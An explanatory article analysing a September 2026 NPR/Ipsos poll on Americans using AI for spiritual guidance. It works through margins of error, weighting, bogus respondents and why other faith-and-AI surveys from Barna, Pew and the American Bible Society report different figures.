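# The NPR/Ipsos Poll on Americans Who Use AI for Spiritual Guidance

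## What did the NPR/Ipsos poll find, and how precise is it?

In September 2026, the US public broadcaster NPR and the polling company Ipsos published a survey of 1,011 American adults on their use of artificial intelligence. Sixty-one percent had used an AI tool, and 11% of those users had sought spiritual guidance from one.

"AI tool" is a broad term that includes chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, which answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. A chatbot runs on a language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations and then tune to be helpful. Spiritual guidance means advice on faith, meaning, prayer or how to live. It doesn't include facts about a religion, such as the date Ramadan begins, although each respondent decides what counts.

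The 11% is a share of Americans who have used an AI tool, not of all Americans. Saying that one American in nine has asked AI for spiritual guidance overstates the finding by more than half.

A search in early December 2026 found no Ipsos press release for this poll and no topline, the document pollsters usually release that lists every question with its results and describes the sample. The exact wording of the questions, the interview dates, the kind of panel and the exact base of the 11% are therefore unconfirmed, and every calculation from the published percentages is approximate. Other Ipsos polls, including an earlier one for NPR, are fully documented. They give a fair idea of how large the errors are likely to be, but Ipsos may not have used the same methods in September.

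### From percentages to people

Sixty-one percent of 1,011 is about 617 people, and 11% of 617 is about 68. The finding about spiritual guidance is based on the answers of those 68 or so people.

Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all adults: 0.61 × 0.11 = 0.067, or 6.7%. *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (US Census Bureau, 2026) lists 269.8 million adult residents on July 1, 2025, so 6.7% is roughly 18 million people. This assumes that nobody outside the 61% had done it, which is reasonable if respondents understood what an AI tool is.

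Rounding alone makes these numbers slightly imprecise. The published 11% could be anywhere from 10.5% to 11.5%, and the 61% anywhere from 60.5% to 61.5%. The 68 people could therefore be anywhere from 64 to 72, and the 18 million anywhere from 17 to 19 million.

The base of 617 is also uncertain. Polls publish weighted percentages, which count some respondents as more than one person and others as less, so multiplying a percentage by the sample size does not give the actual number of people who chose an answer. The two numbers can differ widely. In the topline of a March 2026 poll for the research group Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) reported that 21% of 2,021 adults had used Google's Gemini in the past week. That would be about 424 people, but the follow-up question to Gemini users has a base of 264. If something similar happened in the September poll and only 400 users answered the question on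 spiritual guidance, the 11% would represent 44 people.

### How far chance could move the figures

A different 1,011 adults would have given somewhat different answers. The margin of error is the range around a survey figure that allows for this luck of the draw, usually at 95% confidence. That means that if a pollster drew fresh random samples again and again and put the range around each result, about 95 ranges in 100 would contain the true figure. For a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection, the formula is

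margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share and n is the number of people in the base. For the 11%, p(1 − p) is 0.11 × 0.89, or 0.0979. Dividing by 617 and taking the square root gives 0.0126, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.025. So the margin is about 2.5 points, and the range runs from 8.5% to 13.5% of users.

The 6.7% who have sought spiritual guidance from an AI tool are a share of all 1,011 respondents. The margin of error is about 1.5 points, which puts the estimate of 18 million people between 14 and 22 million. The 61% has a larger margin, 3 points, but it matters much less because 3 is about a twentieth of 61, whereas 1.5 is more than a fifth of 6.7.

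The plus-or-minus form has a defect when percentages are small, since it treats the range as symmetrical and can even dip below zero. In the documentation of the March poll, Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the researchers use a Wilson interval instead:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. (Epoch AI uses 1.645, for 90% confidence, so its published ranges are narrower than 95% ranges from the same data would be.) For 11% of 617, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 8.8% to 13.7%, a slight upward shift.

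Weighting makes a bigger difference. No sample matches the population exactly: it may hold too many graduates, say, and too few people under 30. The pollster corrects this by giving each respondent a weight, below one for groups that are too large and above one for groups that are too small. The correction reduces bias at a price in precision, because the results now lean on fewer people. The statistician Leslie Kish's effective sample size expresses the price:

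effective n = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose 100 people answer a poll, and half get a weight of 1.5 and the other half 0.5. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 125, so the effective sample size is 100² / 125, or 80. The 100 interviews carry as much information as 80 from a simple random sample. The design effect is the ratio of the actual to the effective sample size, 100 / 80, or 1.25. Weighting multiplies the margin of error by the square root of the design effect, which makes it about 12% larger here.

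The nearest guide to the September poll's design effect is a foreign policy poll that Ipsos ran for NPR in December 2025 with 1,021 adults, nearly the same number. Ipsos (2026) reported a design effect of 1.09 for that poll and a margin of error of 3.3 points, compared with 3.1 under simple random sampling. Other surveys have larger design effects. Pew Research Center (2026) gave a margin of 1.6 points for the 5,119 adults in its February survey on AI, where the simple formula yields 1.4 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.4. The topline of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a probability-based survey of 1,330 adults, lists a design effect of 1.68. The table applies the lowest and highest of these design effects to the NPR/Ipsos figures.

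| Figure | Approximate base | Margin, simple random sample | Margin, design effect 1.09 | Margin, design effect 1.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% of adults have used an AI tool | 1,011 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 11% of users have sought spiritual guidance | 617 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 6.7% of all adults have done so | 1,011 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| A 50% share among those who have done so | 68 | 11.9 | 12.4 | 15.4 |

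The main finding holds even in the last column. A share of users between 8% and 14% is small, but it still means well over ten million adults.

The 68 people in the bottom row are too few to describe precisely by age, church attendance or religious affiliation. If half of them were under 35, the true share under 35 could be anywhere from 38% to 62%, before any allowance for weighting. Comparisons within the group are even less precise, since two groups of 34 would have to differ by about 24 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. In the March topline, Ipsos withheld results for groups of fewer than 100 respondents, including the 91 people who had used the chatbot Grok. Under that rule, it would also withhold any results for the 68.

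Comparing groups of users is more feasible because the bases are larger, but 617 people are still too few for precise comparisons. If 8% of 150 users from one faith and 14% of 150 users from another had sought spiritual guidance, the margin of error on that 6-point difference would be about 7 points, so two groups with identical habits could easily produce it. In the December poll for NPR, the margin rose from 3.3 points for all adults to 6.2 for the 268 Republicans, and a religious minority in a sample of a thousand would be a far smaller group.

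### How the respondents came to be in the sample

All of these margins assume random selection. A probability panel meets that condition, at least at recruitment, because the pollster draws its members at random, for example from a list of postal addresses, and then sends them surveys over the years. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered, often through advertisements or reward sites, and the pollster commonly fills quotas for age, sex and region so that the sample resembles the population. Nobody knows what chance a given adult had of ending up in an opt-in sample, so the formula for the margin of error does not strictly apply to it.

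Ipsos runs both kinds of survey. Its US probability panel is KnowledgePanel, which it used for the December 2025 poll for NPR. Ipsos draws households for that panel from the US Postal Service's file of delivery addresses, invites the people who live there, and gives a tablet and an internet connection to members who have none. But Ipsos does not use this method for every survey. For a 21-country survey for Google in autumn 2025, Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 1,000 Americans through KnowledgePanel but used its own online panels, partner sources and "river sampling" (catching people as they browse the web) in the other 20 countries. For a January 2026 survey of 1,120 US adults about attention, Ipsos (2026) gave a "credibility interval" of 3.6 points, a term pollsters commonly use when the theory of random sampling does not apply.

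KnowledgePanel is the most likely source of the September poll's sample, since that poll, like the December one, surveyed about a thousand adults for NPR. This is an inference, but it matters a good deal, as the calculations about false answers in the next few pages show.

Random recruitment also leaves some gaps that weighting may not close. Ipsos weighted the December poll by age and gender, race and ethnicity, education, region, metropolitan status, household income and party identification, but not by religion. If people who agree to join a survey panel are more or less devout than the country as a whole, this weighting would not directly correct the difference, which could affect results on spiritual guidance. Ipsos also conducted the December interviews only in English. If it did the same in September, that poll would have missed adults who don't speak English, and the estimate of 18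 million would depend on the assumption that they behave like everyone else.

### Why false answers inflate a rare behavior

Some respondents give a wrong answer because they misread the question, click carelessly, or want to finish and collect a reward. These errors roughly cancel out for a common behavior, but they push the figure up for a rare one because many more people could mistakenly say yes than no.

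Suppose that 9% of AI users have truly sought spiritual guidance, and that 2% of the others say yes wrongly. Among 617 users, about 56 have done it. Of the remaining 561, 2% is 11 people. The poll then counts 67 yes answers and reports 10.8%, which rounds to 11%. One yes in six is false, and nothing in the published figure gives it away. In general, if t is the true share, f the share of non-doers who wrongly say yes and m the share of doers who wrongly say no,

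observed share = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

The same 2% rate of false yes answers would barely change the estimate for a common behavior. If 60% of adults had used an AI tool, the estimate would rise to 60.8%.

Some false answers make the figure too low. People forget a single conversation from last year, and some may be embarrassed to admit that they asked a machine about God. But if the true share is 9%, then to offset the 2% of false yes answers, about one in five people who had used AI for spiritual guidance would have to say they hadn't. That is possible with a sensitive subject, but it requires a much higher rate of false no answers than of false yes answers, so the safer guess is that false answers make the figure too high on balance.

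Interviewing 10,000 adults would shrink the margin of error on the 11% to 0.8 points, but it would not reduce the 1.8 points that false answers add.

Bogus answers are common in opt-in samples. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested this for Pew Research Center on an opt-in sample of 11,114 adults from November 2024. The survey included four questions to which virtually nobody could truthfully say yes. Six percent said they used Fizzypress, a social network Pew had made up. Nine percent said they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which ceased to exist in 1920. Eight percent said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which the Coast Guard has only ever had two, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Altogether, 18% said yes to at least one question. A sample of that quality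 could produce a figure like 11% for seeking spiritual guidance from AI even if nobody had done so.

These errors are not random. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources, two of which had recruited their members by address. It estimated that about 4% to 7% of respondents in the opt-in sources were bogus, and found that they tended to choose positive answers. Bogus respondents also tend to say that they are young or Hispanic. When Pew asked an opt-in sample in February 2022 whether they had a license to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of the adults under 30 said they did. A finding from an opt-in sample that young people in particular do something unusual therefore deserves extra suspicion.

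This problem is much smaller in probability panels because of how they recruit. People who fill in surveys for money can join an opt-in panel, even several times, and answer as many questionnaires as they can, but they can't sign up for a probability panel because it picks its members from a list of addresses. Mercer cites a 2023 comparison in which 8% of opt-in respondents and between 1% and 2% of probability-panel respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, many of them about rare characteristics.

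Even 1% or 2% of respondents saying yes to everything would matter, because the September poll's 11% is a share of AI users, and all of these respondents would count as users. Two percent of 1,011 adults is 20 people, all of whom would be among the 617 users and the 68 who reported seeking guidance. Removing them from both groups leaves 48 of 597, or 8%. With 1%, the result is about 9.5%. So if Ipsos used KnowledgePanel, false answers probably raised the 11% by one to three points, which is about as large as the margin of error but in one direction only. If it used an opt-in sample without good screening, the 11% would be close to worthless as a measure of how many people seek this guidance.

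Screening can help in either case. When Mercer removed everyone who had said yes to a trap question, the share of the opt-in sample that answered yes to nearly everything fell from 7% to 1%. Ipsos used a similar check on KnowledgePanel for the October 2026 wave of Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026). The list of AI services included a fictitious one, and Ipsos removed the respondents who picked it before delivering the data. It is unknown whether the September poll had such a check.

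### What a yes can cover

Suppose now that every one of the 68 answered carefully and honestly. They may still have meant quite different things.

The poll's figures seem to cover anything a person has ever done with an AI tool. If so, someone who typed one question after a funeral in 2024 counts the same as someone who talks to a chatbot about prayer every night. Such a figure can hardly fall from year to year, because people who try something once stay in the count for good. It also doesn't measure how much spiritual guidance chatbots give on an ordinary day. General AI use is often light. In the March topline, 34% of people who had used an AI service in the past week had done so on only one day, and 62% of past-week users described their heaviest day as one or two quick tasks. Most of the 68 could well be occasional users too, but the 11% figure doesn't show whether they are.

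The word "used" in the 61% is just as vague, and it determines who is counted in the base. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, based on an Elon University survey in May 2026. Ipsos had found about 50% for AI services in March. The share of people who have ever used something can't be lower than the share who used it in the past week, so the 61% and the 65% do not measure the same activity in the same population. Part of the problem is that other products now include AI. Among Gemini users in the March poll, 47% said they had seen an AI-generated summary at the top of ordinary Google results, and 39% said they had opened Gemini and typed a question into a chat; respondents could give both answers. Someone who searches for a Bible verse and reads the summary above the links has used AI in some sense,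 but many such people would say they have not.

This affects the 11% more than the 6.7%. If a different definition made half of all adults count as users, the same 68 people who sought guidance would be 13% of users. If three quarters counted, they would be 9%. In both cases they would still be 6.7% of all adults, so the 6.7% is the better number to quote for most purposes, even though no headline uses it.

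"Sought" suggests intention, so it should exclude someone who asked for help with a divorce and got an unrequested remark about forgiveness, and probably also a pastor who used ChatGPT to tidy up a sermon. But respondents clicking through a list may not read the verb so closely. The question format also affects answers. Some surveys ask for a yes or no on each activity, while others ask people to tick all that apply from a list. The March poll used both formats for different questions. Separate yes/no questions make respondents consider each item, but they also give people who tend to answer yes another chance to do so.

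In that poll, Ipsos also asked past-week users whether they had "ever used an AI service" for each of nine tasks. Eighty percent had looked up information or recommendations, 55% had used it for advice or learning, 26% for personal reflection or chatting for fun, and 10% for friendship or companionship. An 11% share for spiritual guidance would be close to the companionship figure at the bottom of that list. The two polls' percentages are based on different groups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that 11% is a believable share for an intimate use of AI.

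"Spiritual guidance" is the vaguest term of all. Some respondents will have thought only of religion, and others of meditation, astrology, or conversations about whether life has a point. Someone who asked a chatbot which psalm to read at a bedside might consider that guidance or just looking something up. A secular person who asked one how to forgive a dying father may have answered no, even if a believer would call the same conversation spiritual.

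## Why do other surveys give such different numbers?

Eleven percent looks low next to other figures in the news. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, about 40% of practicing Christians said AI had helped them spiritually, 30% of all adults rated its spiritual advice as highly as a pastor's, and 73% of adults wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith. The pollsters surveyed different groups and used different methods, but the main difference is in what they asked. A person may have asked AI for spiritual guidance, found it helpful, be willing to trust it, or approve of other people using it. Anyone who found it helpful must have tried it, but otherwise a person can answer yes to any one of these questions and no to any other.

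### Having done it

The survey most like the NPR/Ipsos poll is State of the Bible 2026, part of an annual series by the American Bible Society, a Christian organization that promotes Bible reading. The research institute NORC at the University of Chicago interviewed 2,649 adults for it between January 8 and 27, 2026, using its probability panel, AmeriSpeak. The society released the AI results in June, including what Americans think of pastors using AI and of using AI to help understand the Bible. According to K-LOVE's *New Data* (2026), a Christian radio network's summary, 58% of adults use AI at least a few times a year, and 81% of those users never use it for biblical insights.

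That leaves 19% of AI users who do, or 0.58 × 0.19 = 11% of all adults. The NPR/Ipsos figure happens to be 11% too, but it is a share of AI users. The NPR/Ipsos poll is therefore lower on both measures, at 11% against 19% among users and 6.7% against 11% among all adults. Chance could explain a gap of about 3 points among users, or 4 with the largest design effect mentioned earlier, but not one of 8. The most likely reason for the gap is the wording. "Biblical insights" covers looking up what a passage means, and many people who do that would not call it seeking guidance.

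The NPR/Ipsos question is also broader because it applies to any religion or none. The AI users in NPR's story on the poll, *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (DeRose, 2026), include a witchcraft practitioner in Virginia and a Jewish man from California. A survey of Christians would miss both, and a survey about the Bible could easily miss the witchcraft practitioner.

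Barna Group, a for-profit company that studies faith and culture, reports much more use within a narrower group. It surveyed 1,514 US adults online in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors in December. Many of its results concern "practicing Christians", whom it defines by their attendance and commitment. In July 2026, Barna reported that about one-third of practicing Christians had turned to AI for spiritual guidance or Bible-related questions in the past month.

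Differences in who was surveyed and what was counted could help explain why Barna's one-third is three times as high as 11%. Practicing Christians have more occasion to ask about faith than the average AI user, and they also use AI more. In Barna's data, 44% of them use it often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all adults. Barna also combined guidance with questions about the Bible, which are probably more common. The State of the Bible survey, which used a probability panel, found that 32% of "Scripture engaged" people (those who read the Bible regularly and let it shape their lives) use AI for biblical insights at least monthly. That similar number makes Barna's one-third easier to believe, although the two groups aren't identical and the 32% may be a share of AI users only.

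Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, often cited in this debate, has no published question about religion. Pew asked, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" and 49% said yes. It then asked those users about nine purposes, from medical advice to entertainment. Pew held back some questions, according to its topline, so it may have asked about religion without publishing the answers. The nearest published item is "emotional support or advice", which 20% of chatbot users, or 10% of all adults, said they used chatbots for. Companionship was rarer, at 8% of users and 4% of adults. Someone who asked a chatbot how to pray after a death might have counted that as emotional support, as a search for information, or as neither. Pew's results therefore can't be used to check the 11%, though like the March Ipsos poll they make it believable.

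### Having found it helpful

The 40% figure also comes from Barna's November survey. Gloo's February press release, *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority in Americans’ Lives, New Research Reveals* (2026), states that roughly four in ten practicing Christians credit AI with some help in their prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth.

Gloo, Barna's partner in this research, benefits commercially if church leaders believe that their members already rely on AI. It is a Nasdaq-listed company that sells technology, including AI, to churches and ministries, and it presented the results at a convention of religious broadcasters that it was sponsoring. This is a good reason to check the survey's questions before relying on the headlines, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

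It is much easier to say yes to a question about help with Bible study than to one about spiritual guidance. A man who asked ChatGPT for the historical background to the Book of Ruth and got a decent answer belongs in the 40%, but he would probably have said no in the NPR/Ipsos poll.

The 40% also can't be converted into a success rate, because the release gives no figure for practicing Christians who tried AI for these purposes and did not find it useful. If half of practicing Christians had tried it, four in five of those who tried would have found it useful, but if nearly all had tried it, fewer than half would have.

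Even the people promoting the research have confused help with trust. Business Wire's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians*, a later press release on the same project, says in a subheading that AI "has helped" nearly half of practicing Christians with such things as prayer and Bible study. In Barna's article of the same name, from May 2026, the figure close to half is 48%, the share who *would trust* AI with their spiritual growth. Anyone comparing the two press releases would think that the share of Christians helped by AI had risen from four in ten to nearly half within months, but both figures come from the same interviews in November 2025.

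### Being willing to trust it

In Barna's best-known result, reported by Christianity Daily, 30% of adults "somewhat" or "strongly" agreed that spiritual advice from AI "is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor". The share was 34% among practicing Christians, 29% among other Christians and 27% among non-Christians.

This statement compares AI with pastors, so people's answers depend on what they think of both. An atheist who would take spiritual advice from neither can truthfully agree that the two are equally trustworthy. The 27% of non-Christians who agreed must include some people like that, so the 30% of all adults who agreed is a poor measure of how many would act on a chatbot's advice. The answers are more informative for practicing Christians, who presumably respect their pastors, and 60% of them disagreed.

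Younger adults agreed more often. Barna's May article gives 39% for Gen Z, the youngest adults, and 44% for Millennials, the generation before them. Christianity Daily's report on the same survey gives 40% for Millennials, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Either figure is too close to Gen Z's to show which generation trusts AI more. If a quarter of the sample were Millennials, or about 380 people, the margin of error on their figure would be 5 points. Both generations are clearly above the average for all adults, but as Pew's trap questions showed, careless or dishonest respondents in opt-in samples often claim to be young.

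On a different question from Barna, 48% of practicing Christians said they would "completely" or "somewhat" trust AI's advice on growing spiritually, the lowest share for any of the seven areas listed for them. Achieving financial stability had the highest, at 61%, and having a sense of meaning or purpose got 54%. Far fewer pastors said they would trust AI, with 12% for spiritual growth and 6% for meaning or purpose.

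Americans look much less trusting in the State of the Bible survey. Only 14% of adults agreed that AI can assist them in understanding the Bible (3% strongly), while 48% disagreed. Part of the difference from Barna's results comes from the answer options. In the State of the Bible survey, 38% of adults neither agreed nor disagreed, or weren't sure. On Barna's question about pastors, only 6% of practicing Christians did not either agree or disagree. When a pollster offers a middle option, people with no firm view tend to take it, and without one many of them mildly agree or disagree.

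Practicing Christians also reported a great deal of worry about AI. Barna found that 83% were concerned about it misinterpreting scripture, compared with 74% of all adults and 94% of pastors. The other worries were as follows:

| Concern | Practicing Christians | Pastors |
|---|---|---|
| AI acting as a replacement for God | 65% | 79% |
| AI replacing pastors or spiritual leaders | 72% | 63% |

Pastors are thus less worried about AI taking over the pastor's role than their most committed members are. Also, 73% of practicing Christians were concerned that AI would cause people to lose their faith.

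If 48% would trust AI with their spiritual growth and 83% worry that it will misread scripture, then at least 31% (48 + 83 − 100) do both. Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, calls this part of the data "genuinely confounding". The two answers need not conflict, because someone can trust a tool "somewhat" and still worry about its mistakes, much as people use a car's navigation system while watching the road.

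Some respondents may have agreed with every statement they were shown. Barna doesn't name the panel it used, but it filled demographic quotas, which is typical of opt-in samples. Pew estimated in 2020 that 4% to 7% of respondents in such samples were bogus. If 5% of Barna's 1,514 adults, about 76 people, said yes to everything, they would also have said that they go to church and that their faith matters to them, so Barna would have classed them as practicing Christians. If that group had 380 members, one in five would be bogus. A true figure of 35% for trust would then appear as 48%, and a true 79% for worry would appear as 83%. Practicing Christians would seem both more trusting and more worried than everyone else, which is the pattern Barna found. The pattern doesn't prove that this happened, and Barna may have removed such respondents, although it doesn't mention any checks in its description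 of the method.

Barna's published margins of error would not cover this problem, and they are too small even for random sampling error. *How AI Is Shaping Bible Interpretation*, like Barna's July release, gives margins of 2.0 points for the 1,514 adults and 2.8 for the 442 pastors. For a share of 50%, the usual formula gives 2.5 and 4.7. The margin for practicing Christians alone would be larger still, around 5 points if there were 380 of them.

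### Approving of it for other people

The 73% comes from an earlier Pew survey, reported in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in English and Spanish from June 9 to 15, 2025, from a panel it recruits mainly through random samples of home addresses. The margin of error was 1.6 points. Respondents could say AI should play "a big role", "a small role" or "no role at all" in each of ten areas, or that they weren't sure. For "advising people about their faith in God", 3% chose a big role, 8% a small one and 73% none.

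Opposition was lower in every other area. Sixty-six percent wanted AI to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, 60% said the same about decisions on how to govern the country, and 36% about mental health support. Yet 73% would let AI help at least a little with their own daily tasks, so these respondents were not hostile to AI in general.

The question about faith is about other people and society, not whether the respondent has asked a chatbot about God or would. It is also narrower than "spiritual guidance", because a Buddhist or an agnostic looking for advice on how to live may not consider that advice about faith in God. Such opinions are also weak evidence of behavior. In June 2025, Pew found that 46% of adults saw at least a small role for AI in mental health support, but eight months later only 10% said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

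Opposition is much lower when a question assumes AI will be involved. Barna asked what AI should do when theologians disagree about a passage. Sixty percent of pastors wanted it to present all the major interpretations without choosing one, and 10% wanted it to name the best. Among practicing Christians, 26% chose each of these options. Only 9% of the pastors and roughly one in five of the Christians said that AI shouldn't interpret such passages at all. That answer was one of several options, and it may have seemed unhelpful to people who had just been asked how AI should handle the problem. Explaining a disputed verse is also a more scholarly task than advising someone about God.

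Some surveys ask about pastors' use of AI, which is a different question because a pastor stands between the AI and the congregation. Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (April 2026) describes a study by the evangelical pollster Lifeway Research. In that study, 44% of Protestant churchgoers saw nothing wrong with pastors using AI to prepare sermons, 43% disagreed, and 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. In the State of the Bible survey, which covers all adults and not just churchgoers, 32% opposed using AI to help develop sermons.

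Surveys differ widely even on how many pastors use AI. Lifeway found that 10% of Protestant pastors were regular users and 32% were experimenting, for a total of 42%. In Barna's *New Research*, only 13% of pastors said they didn't use AI in ministry, which implies that 87% did. Lifeway asked pastors to choose a description of themselves, with options that included "waiting", "avoiding" and "ignoring". Barna's total includes brainstorming, graphic design and other work behind the scenes. A pastor who once made a flyer with an AI image generator could count as a user in Barna's survey but choose "waiting" in Lifeway's. Gloo reports that 41% of pastors use AI for Bible study, the use closest to spiritual guidance.

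### How 11%, 40% and 73% can all be true

Of 1,000 American adults who match the surveys, about 730 think AI should play no role in advising people about their faith, 110 would give it some role, and 160 aren't sure or gave no answer. The NPR/Ipsos poll implies that 610 of the 1,000 have used an AI tool and 67 have sought spiritual guidance from one. Those 67 could all be among the 270 who don't object, though some of them may object, since people often do things they wouldn't recommend to others.

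The 40% figure is harder to explain. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 are practicing Christians. Forty percent of them is 100 people whom AI has helped with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth, which is more than the 67 in the whole population who have sought guidance. If everyone who got such help had also sought guidance, practicing Christians could make up no more than 17% of adults, and at 17% they would account for all 67. The fact that the percentages describe different groups therefore explains only part of the gap.

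Bible study probably accounts for most of the rest. The State of the Bible survey implies that 110 of the 1,000 use AI for biblical insights. That group could include Barna's 100, but only if nearly all of the 110 are practicing Christians who found AI useful, which seems unlikely. The true share of practicing Christians whom AI has helped may well be closer to 30% than to 40%, perhaps because some of Barna's respondents said yes too readily. So the three figures are compatible if the 40% includes a good deal of ordinary Bible study and perhaps some false answers.

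The remaining conflict is between Barna, which found that 30% of adults consider AI as trustworthy as a pastor, and Pew, which found that 11% want AI to play any role in advising people about faith. Some people may think that AI gives decent advice but still want humans to do the advising. Others trust neither AI nor pastors, so they may rate the two as equally trustworthy without wanting advice from AI. Pew's figure is the better measure of what Americans want because its sample was larger and randomly recruited, and its question doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the clergy.

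### Which figures can be compared

The table groups the main results by what the pollsters measured.

| Measure | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Use** | NPR/Ipsos, published September 2026; 1,011 adults | 11% of AI users have sought spiritual guidance from an AI tool (6.7% of adults) |
| | State of the Bible, January 2026; 2,649 adults | 19% of AI users use it for biblical insights (11% of adults) |
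| | Barna, November 2025; practicing Christians among 1,514 adults | About one-third asked AI for spiritual guidance or about the Bible in the past month |
| | Pew Research Center, February 2026; 5,119 adults | 20% of chatbot users use one for emotional support or advice (10% of adults) |
| **Help** | Gloo and Barna, November 2025; practicing Christians | About 40% say AI has helped with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth |
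| **Trust** | Barna, November 2025; 1,514 adults | 30% say AI's spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's (34% of practicing Christians) |
| | Barna, November and December 2025; practicing Christians and 442 pastors | 48% of practicing Christians and 12% of pastors would trust AI with spiritual growth |
| | State of the Bible, January 2026; 2,649 adults | 14% agree that AI can assist them in understanding the Bible |
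| **Approval** | Kennedy and colleagues for Pew, June 2025; 5,023 adults | 73% want AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God |
| | State of the Bible, January 2026; 2,649 adults | 32% oppose clergy using AI to help develop sermons |
| | Lifeway Research, published April 2026; Protestant churchgoers | 44% see nothing wrong with AI in sermon preparation |

The 11% and the 19% of AI users are the best pair for judging the NPR/Ipsos result, provided that Ipsos also used a probability panel. Barna's one-third and the 32% of Scripture-engaged people are a rougher pair. Comparisons within a single survey, such as Pew's results for faith and for mental health, are safer because the sample and the answer options stay the same. Comparing a figure for use with one for trust or approval does not show whether either is accurate.

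None of these surveys shows whether more people are seeking spiritual guidance from AI than before. The NPR/Ipsos figure comes from a single poll. Barna and Gloo write in their titles that AI "is becoming" a spiritual authority, but their results come from one survey of adults, which they have published in installments since February 2026. Readers could easily mistake the installments for new polls.

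The American Bible Society has repeated one relevant question. In its 2024 survey, 37% of adults said they would view a pastor who used AI to prepare sermons unfavorably, according to Baptist Press (2024). By January 2026 the share was 32%. Each survey had about 2,500 respondents, so chance could explain a change of 2.6 points, or 3.4 with a large design effect. The 5-point drop is therefore probably real, but the society found that people had become unsure or neutral rather than accepting. The question also covers only pastors' sermon preparation, not people's own use of AI for spiritual guidance.

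Christianity Today's *AI Preachers and Teachers?* (2024) reported the society's other result from that year, that 68% of people didn't think AI could help with their spiritual practices. This result is too old to show current opinion. In 2026, 48% disagreed that AI could help them understand the Bible, but the questions differ, so the 20-point gap doesn't show that skepticism fell. In 2024, people who were less engaged with the Bible were more hopeful about AI, whereas in 2026 the Scripture engaged were more optimistic about its benefits than everyone else. If the society measured optimism the same way both times, committed Bible readers have warmed to AI faster than the rest of the country.

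Two Barna figures on pastors who write sermons with AI don't show a trend, because they measure different things. In 2024, 12% of pastors felt *comfortable* writing sermons with AI, while the newer figure of 24% counts pastors who use it to write *or edit* them. Barna compares the two when it writes that sermon writing with AI "has nearly doubled since 2024".

The best evidence of growth is indirect. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew's report on its February survey, found that about half of adults use chatbots, whereas 33% had ever used one in August 2024. Pew changed the wording in between, from "have you ever used" to "do you ever use". If anything, that should have lowered the figure, since it leaves out people who tried a chatbot once and stopped. If a steady 11% of chatbot users had sought spiritual guidance, growth in chatbot use alone would have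 raised their share of all adults from 3.6% to 5.4% over those 18 months.

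## What do people ask chatbots about religion?

Survey answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the messages themselves, and in October 2026 published an analysis of those about religion. ChatGPT received about 70 million requests about religion a week from September 2025 to September 2026, according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). Of these, 45% were about Islam and 34% about Christianity.

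The table converts OpenAI's percentages into weekly requests and sets them against the size of each religion, using Pew Research Center's estimates for 2020.

| Religion | Share of requests | Requests a week | Adherents worldwide | Weekly requests per 1,000 adherents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam | 45% | 31.5 million | 2.0 billion | 16 |
| Christianity | 34% | 23.8 million | 2.3 billion | 10 |
| Hinduism | 4% | 2.8 million | 1.2 billion | 2 |
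| Judaism | 2% | 1.4 million | 14.8 million | 95 |
| Buddhism | 1% | 0.7 million | 324 million | 2 |
| Everything else | 14% | 9.8 million | | |

If people asked only about their own religion, Jews would be sending nine times as many requests per person as Christians. The popularity of chatbots in the United States and Israel, where most Jews live, can hardly explain a gap of this size. Many people asking about Judaism are probably students, Christians reading the Old Testament, or people following the news. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*, another report on the analysis, also raises the possibility that some users were learning about other faiths.

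Access to ChatGPT matters too, since OpenAI doesn't offer it in China, which has tens of millions of Buddhists. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes an increasingly global user base, and growth in countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Egypt would push up Islam's share. Religion is a compulsory school subject in Indonesia and Pakistan, so part of the 45% is bound to be homework. Everyday Muslim practice also raises many questions with definite answers, such as what breaks a fast or how to make up a missed prayer.

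The NPR/Ipsos sample looks nothing like this. About 1% of American adults are Muslim, so a poll of 1,011 people would include roughly ten.

### Scripture first, guidance later

OpenAI also divided the requests by purpose. About 22 million a week, or 31%, were about studying religious texts. Another 16 million were about understanding practices and holidays, and a similar number were about "beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance", in The Christian Post's wording. That last group is the nearest match to the NPR/Ipsos question and makes up about 23% of the total (16 million of 70 million). The news reports don't describe the remaining 16 million.

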